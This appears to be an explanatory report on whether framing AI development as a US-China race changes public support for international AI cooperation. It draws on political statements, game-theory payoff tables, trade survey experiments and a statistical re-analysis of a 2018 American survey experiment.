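# How framing AI as a race affects public support for international cooperation on AI

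## What the race frame is and how its effect on opinion is tested

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China. This description, called a race frame, presents AI development as a contest that one country or company will win and the others will lose. Many writers have opinions about whether hearing this frame makes people more or less willing to support international cooperation on AI, but few researchers have tested this directly.

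The question matters because leaders give rivalry with China as their reason for not slowing or regulating AI. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Five days later, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Voters also hear these arguments, and they have some say in the outcome. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and AI was an election issue there in 2026. Voters' influence is limited because governments sign many agreements that most citizens never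 hear about, but voters would probably notice a treaty that holds back a technology in which they think their country is winning.

"Cooperation" can mean signing treaties that bind countries to limits, setting up an oversight body that several countries run together to monitor or manage advanced AI, or adopting shared safety standards that each country applies at home. It can also mean smaller steps, such as those the Center for American Progress proposed for the US-China talks planned for September 2026: an emergency line for AI incidents (an "AI red phone"), an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a standing working group, open publication of research on controlling AI models, and a joint presidential statement. Someone could easily favor the emergency line and oppose a treaty, so a survey result about one kind of cooperation can't be assumed to hold for the others.

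### Two messages, two races

People who describe AI as a race draw opposite conclusions about what to do. A winning message urges the speaker's own side to get or stay ahead. For example, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this advertisement.

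A danger message stresses the harm that racing could do to everyone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The statement still describes a race, in which "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But unlike Wang's advertisement, it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down at once.

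The question "does race framing reduce support for cooperation?" is too coarse. The two messages may move opinion in different directions, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the other. Some critics of the race frame, instead of warning of danger, deny that the United States and China are in a race at all, which is a different message to give survey respondents.

Real speeches and essays don't always fit these definitions neatly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used both messages within a few paragraphs of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute, and also wrote that declining to build the technology may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Someone who changed their mind about treaties after reading the essay could have been responding to either message.

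Who is racing also matters, because it changes the obvious remedy. A national regulator can restrain companies under its own laws, whereas restraining a rival state takes some kind of agreement with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of technology companies competing for market share and investors' money, in a sentence that does not mention China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races directly between states.

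The races do reinforce each other, though. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) sets out the argument that Washington leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the contest with China, so controlling the companies first requires a US-China agreement. If that is right, opinion on treaties may be hard to separate from opinion on domestic regulation, but a survey question still has to specify which of them it is about.

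### From a 2018 warning to the dispute of September 2026

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that an actual race carries risks, and that describing AI development as a race also carries risks, even if no race is taking place. The risks they listed were cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI that might encourage collaboration.

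Hagendorff (2019) argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that talk of a race sorts people into an in-group and an out-group, which makes competitors look like enemies, and that the race can become global cooperation only if people abandon this habit. This is a plausible account of how the frame could lower support for treaties, but like the 2018 warning, it is an argument rather than a measurement.

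In the following years, the companies' own language changed. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) traced a shift over roughly two years, from AI for the benefit of all humanity to a zero-sum struggle in which the great danger is that China gets there first. The race frame was in the title of US policy by July 23, 2025, when the Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The plan's opening lines, reprinted by Asia Times, compare AI to the space race and call it imperative that "the United States and its allies win this race".

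The words "and its allies" make the winning message compatible with a good deal of international cooperation, provided the rival is not part of it. In the diplomacy section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration proposes an enduring global alliance around American technology and, in the same list, proposes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. A survey that asks about "working with other countries on AI" without naming them could miss this distinction, because respondents might be picturing Britain and Japan.

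After the plan, Trump and David Sacks also used the race frame in arguments about domestic AI regulation. In November 2025 Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard in place of state AI laws, and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, held that regulation would make the United States fall behind in a potentially existential contest.

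In September 2026, several leaders of companies in the AI race backed a slowdown. On September 12, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for a joint slowdown, safety standards coordinated by democratic governments, and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella showed signs of agreement.

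Trump called the warnings a hoax and said the country must keep its lead over China. Superville and Tang quote Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepting the need for "some guardrails" but insisting that the country not lose its edge, since that would threaten national security. Sacks raised objections unrelated to China. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals, and added that a company worried about its own models was free to slow down by itself. On the other side, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, hoped for "mutual slowing" by the United States and China and called a continued race equally dangerous.

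### Who promotes the frame, and what they get from it

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives the fullest account of who spreads the message about winning the AI race, and most of those it names are companies and investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's planned AI policy, and tied every proposal to the rivalry.

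It is harder to establish why people invoke the race than to show that they do. The article's author grants that some of these people are sincere. The author also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that the article describes as an influence on the Biden administration's China policy. Officials have used the race with China to justify different policies, which complicates any simple story about lobbying. Biden's officials cited it as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Trump's cited it as a reason to deregulate, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

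The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the strongest claim about what the frame does to policy. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, names the target the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. For that belief to make strategic sense, Abiri argues, three things have to be true:

- a burst of deregulated speed must produce a lasting lead;
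- regulation must slow innovation by a serious amount;
- the speed must add more to national security than the missing oversight takes away.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri draws partly on environmental rules to assess the cost of regulation, citing reviews of the research that find small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also argues that unregulated AI weakens security by giving adversaries tools for disinformation and, later, for biological weapons. In this account, each country drops its safeguards out of fear of the others, all of them end up more exposed, and international coordination is reduced to declarations without force.

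This is a persuasive criticism of the reasoning, but it slightly oversimplifies what has happened, because race talk has not driven out all regulation. In June 2026, the same administration that talks of winning used export control law to take two advanced Anthropic models off the market over security fears. The Center for American Progress says the administration has since been running a secret licensing system for the most capable American models. Abiri also blames the belief's survival partly on "a public primed to see competition everywhere", but cites work on the psychology of hawkish bias, which does not show that race talk changes what people think about AI treaties.

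In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes a more direct obstacle to cooperation. Xiao writes that in an adversarial contest, a politician can hardly propose a joint project without appearing "to concede advantage". This claim depends on how the public would react, or at least on how politicians expect it to react.

The reply to all these critics is that the rivalry is real and losing it would be harmful. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules and norms that govern it, and that the United States and its allies risk squandering a substantial advantage in computing power. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, is skeptical of race talk for most countries but calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Even Werner, who wants less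 race language, believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

Transformer disputes the premise. China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power as a state-led push for it would require. Werner worries that the talk could be self-fulfilling, because China's leaders have every reason to speed up if American companies keep saying that the loser faces permanent subordination.

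Researchers can study public opinion without settling that dispute, because a description's accuracy does not determine whether its wording changes people's minds.

### Isolating a framing effect

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how an issue is described while the facts stay the same. The standard test for one is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign the text or question each respondent sees.

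In a hypothetical experiment, a polling firm randomly splits 2,000 American adults into two groups of 1,000. One group reads that the United States and China "are both developing more powerful AI". The other reads that they "are racing each other to develop more powerful AI". Both groups are then asked whether the United States should sign a treaty with China that limits the most powerful systems. The first group is the control group because it did not read the race wording. If 60% of the control group and 54% of the other group say yes, the estimated effect of the race wording is the difference, minus 6 percentage points.

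The random split does the work here. Patriots, pessimists, Republicans and people who never read the news land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with traits that the researchers never thought to measure. That leaves two explanations for the gap, the wording and luck, and one can calculate how much luck to allow for. With shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of size $n$, the standard error of the difference is

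$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 2.2 points in this case. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the effect plausibly lies between roughly −10 and −2 points. With 500 people per group the interval would just reach zero, and the same 6-point gap would no longer be convincing. Small experiments on this subject can easily miss real effects.

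The control group also shows which message changed support, and in which direction. A study might test only a winning message and a danger message, and find that 54% of people who read the first support a treaty, compared with 60% of those who read the second. Without a group that read neither, researchers couldn't tell whether the winning message lowered support, the danger message raised it, or both.

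An ordinary poll, however large, cannot show whether the race frame changes people's opinions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China as highly important. This result is consistent with two explanations. Republicans may have picked up this view from a Republican president who talks about winning, or they may have worried about China long before and liked a candidate who did too.

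Comparing countries has the same problem. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, cites European survey data in which public opinion varies with how the media frame AI, but the countries also differ in their economies, schools and histories. Polls from before and after September 2026 would not isolate the effect of Trump's remarks either, because the public heard Amodei's warning in the same week.

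Survey experiments have their own weaknesses. Respondents read a few lines once, hear no counterarguments, and usually answer within minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what they will think in a month. If the race text also says that the winner will dominate the world, respondents receive a new claim as well as a new description, and the measured effect mixes the two. Control groups also hear race talk outside the survey. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published their American experiment on arms-race messages in 2019, talk of a race with China was about two years old. People recruited for a control group now have heard it for years in speeches and television advertisements. If a new study finds no effect, it may be because race talk doesn't change opinion, or because it had already changed opinion before the survey began.

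## Why rivalry could lower or raise support: theory and experiments on trade and foreign policy

Researchers have tested how rivalry affects public support for cooperation more often in trade than in AI. In theory, a race frame might lower support for an AI treaty for three reasons and raise it for two. The experiments on trade and foreign policy are relevant to most of these reasons, but no experiment involves a technology that could harm both sides at once.

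### Why support might fall

Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival. Someone who cares about them may reject a deal that makes both countries richer if the other country gains more. This concern makes most sense when a rival can turn money into weapons. For AI, it predicts opposition to any treaty that helps China catch up, such as one under which the two countries share research or the leader slows down more than the follower. But someone who cares only about the countries' ranking ought to favor a limit that freezes both where they are, because it would lock in an American lead.

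A person might want both countries to slow down and still oppose a treaty for fear that China would sign it and carry on in secret. Scott Bessent's remark that the Chinese wouldn't pause relies on something close to this fear. If the fear shapes public opinion, support should depend heavily on inspection, and talk of a ruthless rival should put off even people who would welcome a slowdown. In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger (2022) found that rhetoric accusing the other country of breaking its trade promises reduced support for US-China trade cooperation among both Americans and Chinese. The fear of cheating is probably greater for AI, because companies train their models inside closed data centers, whereas anyone can look up a tariff.

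The third reason is loyalty to one's own nation. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, varied which countries would gain or lose from a trade policy, and found that Americans chose what was best for Americans over what produced the largest total gain. A loyal person gives foreigners' gains little weight but, unlike someone concerned with relative gains, doesn't count them as a loss. If loyalty shapes opinion on AI, appeals to humanity as a whole should persuade few people, and many should resist a joint oversight body in which foreigners could overrule their own government. Loyal Americans could still support a treaty that clearly made Americans safer.

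### Why support might rise

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three risks for the United States: it could lose the race, it could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or AI itself could win and all of humanity would lose. The first two are familiar from older arms races. In the third case, the rival would lose too, but that would be no comfort. People who take that possibility seriously should support a treaty even with a country they dislike, and their support should be stronger the greater they think the danger is. National loyalty would then be a reason to support the treaty, since their fellow citizens would be among the victims.

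The other reason rivalry could raise support is that people may think only an agreement can stop a race. Someone can believe that the United States is right to keep racing as long as China does, and want a treaty for that reason. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took roughly this position. If people hold this view, support for stopping together should be much higher than support for stopping alone. A poll question about "pausing AI" that doesn't specify who else would pause won't distinguish between the two.

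### One race, two games

A payoff table with invented numbers shows how these reasons interact. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Leaving danger aside, a country gets 5 if it races alone and wins, 3 if both restrain, 1 if both race, and 0 if it restrains while the other wins.

Racing also carries a danger, $d$, which lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount if either races, because an uncontrollable AI system would not stay in the country that built it. One can think of $d$ as the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss to each country, so a 10% chance of each losing 30 points gives $d = 3$. Each cell shows the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

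| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −d, 5 − d |
| **United States races** | 5 − d, −d | 1 − d, 1 − d |

For a small and a large danger, the American payoffs are:

| Outcome | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | −2 |
| Only China races | −1 | −3 |

When $d = 1$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China restrains, and 0 instead of −1 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, although they would each get 3 if both restrained.

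When $d = 3$, winning is no longer worth the risk if China restrains, because the United States gets 3 by restraining too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better to race (−2) than to hold back (−3). This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to restrain if it trusts the other to do the same. It has two stable outcomes: both restrain or both race. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when $d$ passes 2.

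*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the second kind of game, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes for a country the same way once it counts the shared risks: joint restraint is best, then racing alone, then both racing, then restraining alone. Both papers conclude that cooperation can be in each country's own interest.

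How much trust does a stag hunt require? If $p$ is the chance that China restrains, restraint is the better choice for the United States when

$$p > \frac{1}{d-1}$$

At $d = 3$ that means a chance above one half, and at $d = 5$ a chance above one quarter. An American who gives China a 30% chance of keeping its word should therefore oppose an unenforced treaty at $d = 3$ and support it at $d = 5$. Greater danger lowers the trust needed to support a treaty, which matters a good deal if most voters distrust China.

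In the table, a winning message raises the perceived value of winning alone, and a danger message raises $d$. If a winning message raises the value of winning alone from 5 to 7, the game at $d = 3$ becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, because racing alone now brings 4. A message that stresses both winning and danger, as Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay did, could lead people to see either game.

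Concern for relative gains makes people less sensitive to danger. If an American subtracts half of China's payoff from the American payoff before comparing outcomes, the danger $d$ has to exceed 7, instead of 2, before joint restraint beats racing alone. If they subtract all of it, $d$ drops out of the calculation, because a disaster that harms both countries equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. People who think mainly about who is ahead should therefore be the hardest to persuade with messages about danger.

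A treaty can still work in a prisoner's dilemma. At $d = 1$, a penalty of slightly more than 1 point for racing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. So the view that only an agreement can stop the race holds in both games, but in the prisoner's dilemma the agreement has to punish racing, while in the stag hunt it mostly has to reassure each side that the other will show restraint.

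The table depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer adds more than 1 point of danger, a country does better to hold back even when its rival races, and neither game describes the situation. A larger problem is that voters don't make these calculations. The table shows which beliefs a message would have to change, but only experiments can show whether messages change them.

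### When the rival gains more

Americans seem to care about relative gains in trade. For *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) showed 850 Americans a trade proposal in August 2018, early in the US-China trade war. The proposal would remove limits on imports from either China or an unnamed "Country X". All participants read that citizens of both countries would benefit, and half also read that the other country's citizens would benefit significantly more.

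On a scale from 0 to 6, that extra sentence lowered support by 0.71 points when the partner was China and by 0.29 points when it was Country X. The drop for Country X could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). It is also uncertain whether rivalry with China makes the effect larger, because a rough calculation from the two p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

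Yeung and Quek told respondents who would gain more from a single deal. A race frame is about who is ahead and who is falling behind. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) came closer to testing that in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*. In the winter of 2020–21, they ran parallel experiments on 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese. Everyone read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups also read a forecast of the two countries' economic power and saw a chart of their economies up to 2030.

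The chart shown to Americans had the United States widening its lead over an unnamed country, an unnamed country overtaking the United States, or China overtaking the United States. Respondents then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). Support averaged 0.7 in the control group, 0.4 among those who read that an unnamed country would overtake the United States, and 0.1 among those who read that China would. Forecasts of a growing American lead made no clear difference.

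Nguyen and colleagues describe these as drops of 43% and 86%, which makes them sound larger than they are. The scale is centered on zero and the averages are close to it, so percentage changes mean little. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 86% drop would be a fall from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16%. A shift of 0.6 points on a five-point scale is still large for a few lines of text and a chart.

Fear of falling behind does not explain all of that shift. No American group saw a forecast in which the United States pulled away from China, so the lowest American figure combines the effect of decline with the effect of naming China. The Chinese results suggest that naming the rival matters by itself. Chinese support was 0.8 in the control group and 0.7 among those who read that their country would fall behind an unnamed one. It was lowest among those who read that China would overtake the United States, even though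 that forecast favored their country.

To find out why decline matters, the researchers asked what respondents expected their country to gain from the international order over the next ten years. By their estimate, this expectation accounts for 97% of the difference in support for trade between the "rising" and "declining" forecasts in the United States, and for 63% in China. That fits the relative gains explanation, but the researchers did not randomize expectations, so the estimates hold only if no other trait, such as general pessimism, shapes both expectations and support for trade.

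The journal version, *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation* (2024), reached the same main conclusion. There is also some evidence from behavior. In *War and Peace* (2025), Jiang, Villeval and colleagues had people play a game in which they could keep the peace or challenge a rival. Conflict was most frequent when economic prospects were declining and least frequent when they were improving.

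For AI, the Nguyen result suggests that telling people "China is about to overtake us" would lower support for cooperation more than telling them "we are winning." Messages about winning the AI race often contain both claims, and a study that tests only "we are winning" might find no effect.

But the result does not carry over easily to treaties that limit AI. A trade agreement helps a rising rival grow, so people who fear decline have a reason to reject it. A treaty that caps the most powerful AI systems would hold back both countries, and someone who believes China is about to take the lead might want that cap as soon as possible. The trade results are therefore a better guide to opinion on sharing AI technology or research than to opinion on mutual limits, where fear of decline could even increase support.

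The forecasts also gave respondents new information about who would be ahead in 2030, so the study doesn't isolate a framing effect. A race frame that adds no new information would probably have a smaller effect.

### When people fear a conflict

Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, found that fear of a rival can go along with more support for cooperation. Bulman studied how security fears affected Americans' views of the tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018, using a nationally representative survey of 1,016 people and a non-representative online survey of 1,015. Bulman estimates that respondents who thought the United States and China had entered a new Cold War were about 15 percent less supportive of the tariffs, after accounting for party, nationalism, education and views of China.

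Bulman's explanation is that these people see trade as a way to prevent war. If fear of war makes people want to trade with a rival, fear of an AI disaster might make them want a treaty with a rival.

The evidence for this is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Only the unrepresentative survey asked about a new Cold War and whether people had changed their minds, so the main finding comes from that sample alone. It also relies on people remembering in 2021 what they had thought of the tariffs about three years earlier. Bulman did not randomize belief in a Cold War, so other differences between respondents could explain the finding. For example, people who follow the news closely may be more likely both to talk of a Cold War and to have heard what the tariffs cost.

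Bulman randomized only whether respondents read a short text saying that countries which trade more with each other are less likely to go to war. Reading it made respondents more likely to agree that trade with China reduces the risk of conflict. It had little effect on those who already thought there was a new Cold War, which fits Bulman's view that they had worked out the argument for themselves.

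Among people worried about war, those who thought that trade prevents it turned against the tariffs, while those who did not think so tended to become more supportive of them. If the same is true of AI, warning about its dangers will raise support for a treaty only among people who think the treaty would work. It could make racing more appealing to the rest, since they would rather their own country build the dangerous technology first. Bulman also cites experiments by Carnegie and Gaikwad in which people avoided trade that would strengthen an adversary's military, and this concern outweighed the hope that trade brings peace.

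### When the danger is China

A message that stresses danger can warn about the race itself or about the rival, and the difference matters for AI. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu tested warnings about the rival on 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023.

Three groups read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War. They also read that China was building a world-class military, stealing information, threatening America's technological competitiveness and subsidizing its own firms. The warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, depending on the group. These respondents then wrote a few sentences about what they had read. The control group read and wrote nothing.

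The researchers then measured support, on a five-point scale, for higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and subsidies for strategic industries. They estimated 24 effects, one for each combination of party, source and policy, and all 24 estimates were in the direction of more support for tougher policy. Most were small, and several were too small to distinguish from zero.

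Of the four, the limits on scientific exchange are the most closely related to AI cooperation. Republicans supported them more than Democrats to begin with, by about half a point. The warning from the Biden administration raised Democrats' support by 0.32 points and Republicans' by 0.03. The expert warning had nearly the same effects, 0.27 and 0.02. So the warnings mainly moved Democrats, who had been more open to working with Chinese scientists.

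Warnings about a threat from China moved Americans' policy views in the same direction in both parties, even when the warning came from the other party's president, but they did not measurably reduce the parties' dislike of each other. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, likewise found that vivid foreign threats do not reduce polarization by themselves. The threats reduced it only when respondents also learned that politicians of both parties agreed on how serious the threat was. There is no such agreement about the dangers of AI, since the president called the September 2026 warnings a hoax. This matters for cooperation because an AI treaty would need votes from both parties in the Senate.

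Yeung and Xu's experiment suggests that more race talk can still affect Americans who have already heard a lot of it. Before any warning, Democrats rated the threat from China at 5.1 out of 7 and Republicans at 5.7, up from 4.2 and 4.7 in a similar experiment that Myrick ran in 2019. The warnings did not raise these ratings, but they did raise support for tougher policies. Reminding people of a threat can apparently change what they want to do about it without changing how large they think it is.

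These results apply well to messages about winning that present China as the threat, and they suggest that such messages would lower support for joint research and perhaps for treaties. No respondent read a message that presented AI as the threat, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of those messages. It would be a mistake to cite this study as evidence that warning people about AI makes them more hawkish.

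The study also gives little support to the idea that rivalry mainly affects nationalists. Yeung and Xu found no strong evidence that nationalism or internationalism (willingness to solve problems jointly with other countries) changed the effect of the warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that nationalism made no difference to how Americans reacted to forecasts of decline, although party did. Support fell by 0.9 points among Republicans when the forecast named China, and by less among Democrats. But Yeung and Quek found a nationalist reaction in 2018. Among respondents who knew that China would gain more, those who believed in supporting their country even when it is wrong rated the deal 1.29 points lower than the others. This analysis was exploratory, and only 62 nationalists were in the group that read about China's larger gains.

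### When the other side moves first

A person who sees the race as a stag hunt should want their country to show restraint when the rival does. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this, run in spring 2023 with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. Respondents read about a trade war that was costly to both countries. In the scenario, one country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods, and the other responded by removing tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion, $50 billion or none of the first country's goods.

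Americans and Chinese both preferred their own government to reciprocate when the other country cut tariffs. Between 67% and 72% of Americans approved when it did, depending on the size of the cut, as did between 77% and 84% of Chinese. Americans were less approving when their government left its tariffs in place after China had cut its own, even though this would have been a relative gain for the United States. But approval dropped sharply in both countries when their own government had cut tariffs first and the rival then cut its own by only half as much.

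This experiment is the best evidence from trade that rivalry need not destroy support for mutual restraint, and it fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. It is limited as a guide to AI because the scenario stated the rival's tariff cut as a fact, which removed the fear of cheating. Under an AI treaty, the public would have to rely on inspectors' word, so that fear would return. An AI version of the experiment could vary how certain respondents are that China has slowed down.

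Public support in China also matters, and American policy can affect it. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan used survey experiments in China and found that US protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Their experiments on technology cooperation had the same result, which makes this the trade study closest to AI. American measures to win the race, such as limits on chip exports, may therefore make joint rules on AI less popular in China too. Lower support there would give Americans who already doubt that China would keep to a treaty another reason to doubt it.

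## The American arms-race experiment published in 2019

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) tested two messages about the danger of a technology and one about winning. None of the trade and foreign policy experiments included a message about a technology's danger. Zhang and Dafoe, at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018. ChatGPT came out more than four years later, so the survey's percentages describe people who had never used it.

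YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched the adult population in gender, age, race and education, according to Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix A* (2019). It then weighted their answers to correct the remaining differences. Zhang and Dafoe report in a later paper from the same survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that they registered nearly all of their analysis in advance. This makes it harder to search for a significant result after seeing the data.

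### What the four groups read

Everyone began with the same sentence, presented as part of a short news article. Leading analysts, it ran, believe that an "AI arms race" is beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Chance decided what came next. The full wording is in *Appendix B* of the survey report:

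- The control group (510 people) read nothing more.
- The nationalism group (505) read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, so as to stay ahead of China, and to develop military AI with American companies. A quotation from a leaked government memo followed. It likened China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that China was on a path to "getting there first."
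- The war-risks group (493) read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that this could set off a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. The text ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity group (492) read the same paragraph about accidents, word for word, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk's. Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and added that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world."

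The nationalism text is a winning message, and the other two are danger messages. The memo's line also suggests that China is pulling ahead, a kind of claim that lowered support for a trade agreement in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

All four groups then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from strongly agree (2) to strongly disagree (−2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Both are trade-off questions, which pair a policy with a downside.

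The second statement gave two examples of cooperation: joint work between American and Chinese AI labs, and common safety standards. Respondents could give only one answer for both, though someone who worries about relative gains might accept the standards and reject the joint work. Zhang and Dafoe did not include a treaty or a joint oversight body as an example.

### What people answered

The table gives the weighted share of each group that agreed with each statement and its average score on the scale from −2 to 2. The scores are recalculated from the published answers by the method described below.

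| Group | Agree: invest in military AI | Score | Agree: cooperate with China | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
| War risks | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

None of the three texts had a statistically significant effect on support for cooperation. Compared with the control group, support was 2.6 points lower after the winning message and 1.8 and 2.7 points higher after the two danger messages. These differences are in the expected directions, but chance could easily produce gaps of that size in groups of 500. In all four groups, supporters of cooperation outnumbered opponents by at least 27 points, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure.

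The nationalism text also did not raise support for military investment, though it seems designed to. People who read that America must invest to stay ahead were slightly less supportive than the control group, but this difference too could be due to chance. The only significant effect on either answer was that of the war-risks text on the military question.

### Where the 27% comes from

The war-risks text reduced the share of people who agreed with military investment from 49.4% to 46.1%. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, describes this as a fall in agreement "by 27%", which a reader could easily take to mean that a quarter of the supporters changed their minds.

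The 27% refers to the average score, and one can reproduce it from the published tables. About 13% of respondents answered "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe gave these people the average score of everyone who did answer, across all four groups, which was about 0.55. For the control group the calculation is

$$\frac{2(23.38)+25.99-8.88-2(4.93)}{100}+0.1334\times 0.55\approx 0.614$$

where the first four numbers are the percentages who strongly agreed, somewhat agreed, somewhat disagreed and strongly disagreed. For the war-risks group it is

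$$\frac{2(18.26)+27.85-12.87-2(6.88)}{100}+0.1245\times 0.55\approx 0.446$$

The difference is 0.168 points, which is 27% of 0.614.

The 27% fall looks large because the scale is centered on zero, as with the percentages in the trade study by Nguyen and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same shift would be from 3.61 to 3.45, a fall of 5%. A better description, from the executive summary of the survey report, is that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support for military investment.

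The score fell by more than the change in the share agreeing would suggest because answers shifted at both ends of the scale. Strong agreement dropped from 23.4% to 18.3%, and total disagreement rose from 13.8% to 19.8%. The war-risks text seems to have had little effect on the answers in between.

The effect may also be a fluke. By a rough calculation from the tables, chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups about 1.5% of the time. But the experiment compared three texts with the control group on two statements, and the probability that at least one of those six comparisons would look this strong by chance is a little under one in ten. Zhang and Dafoe required stronger evidence from each test elsewhere in the survey, when they ran ten or thirteen at once (*Appendix C*). The same correction for six tests would require a probability below 0.8%, which this result would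 not meet.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

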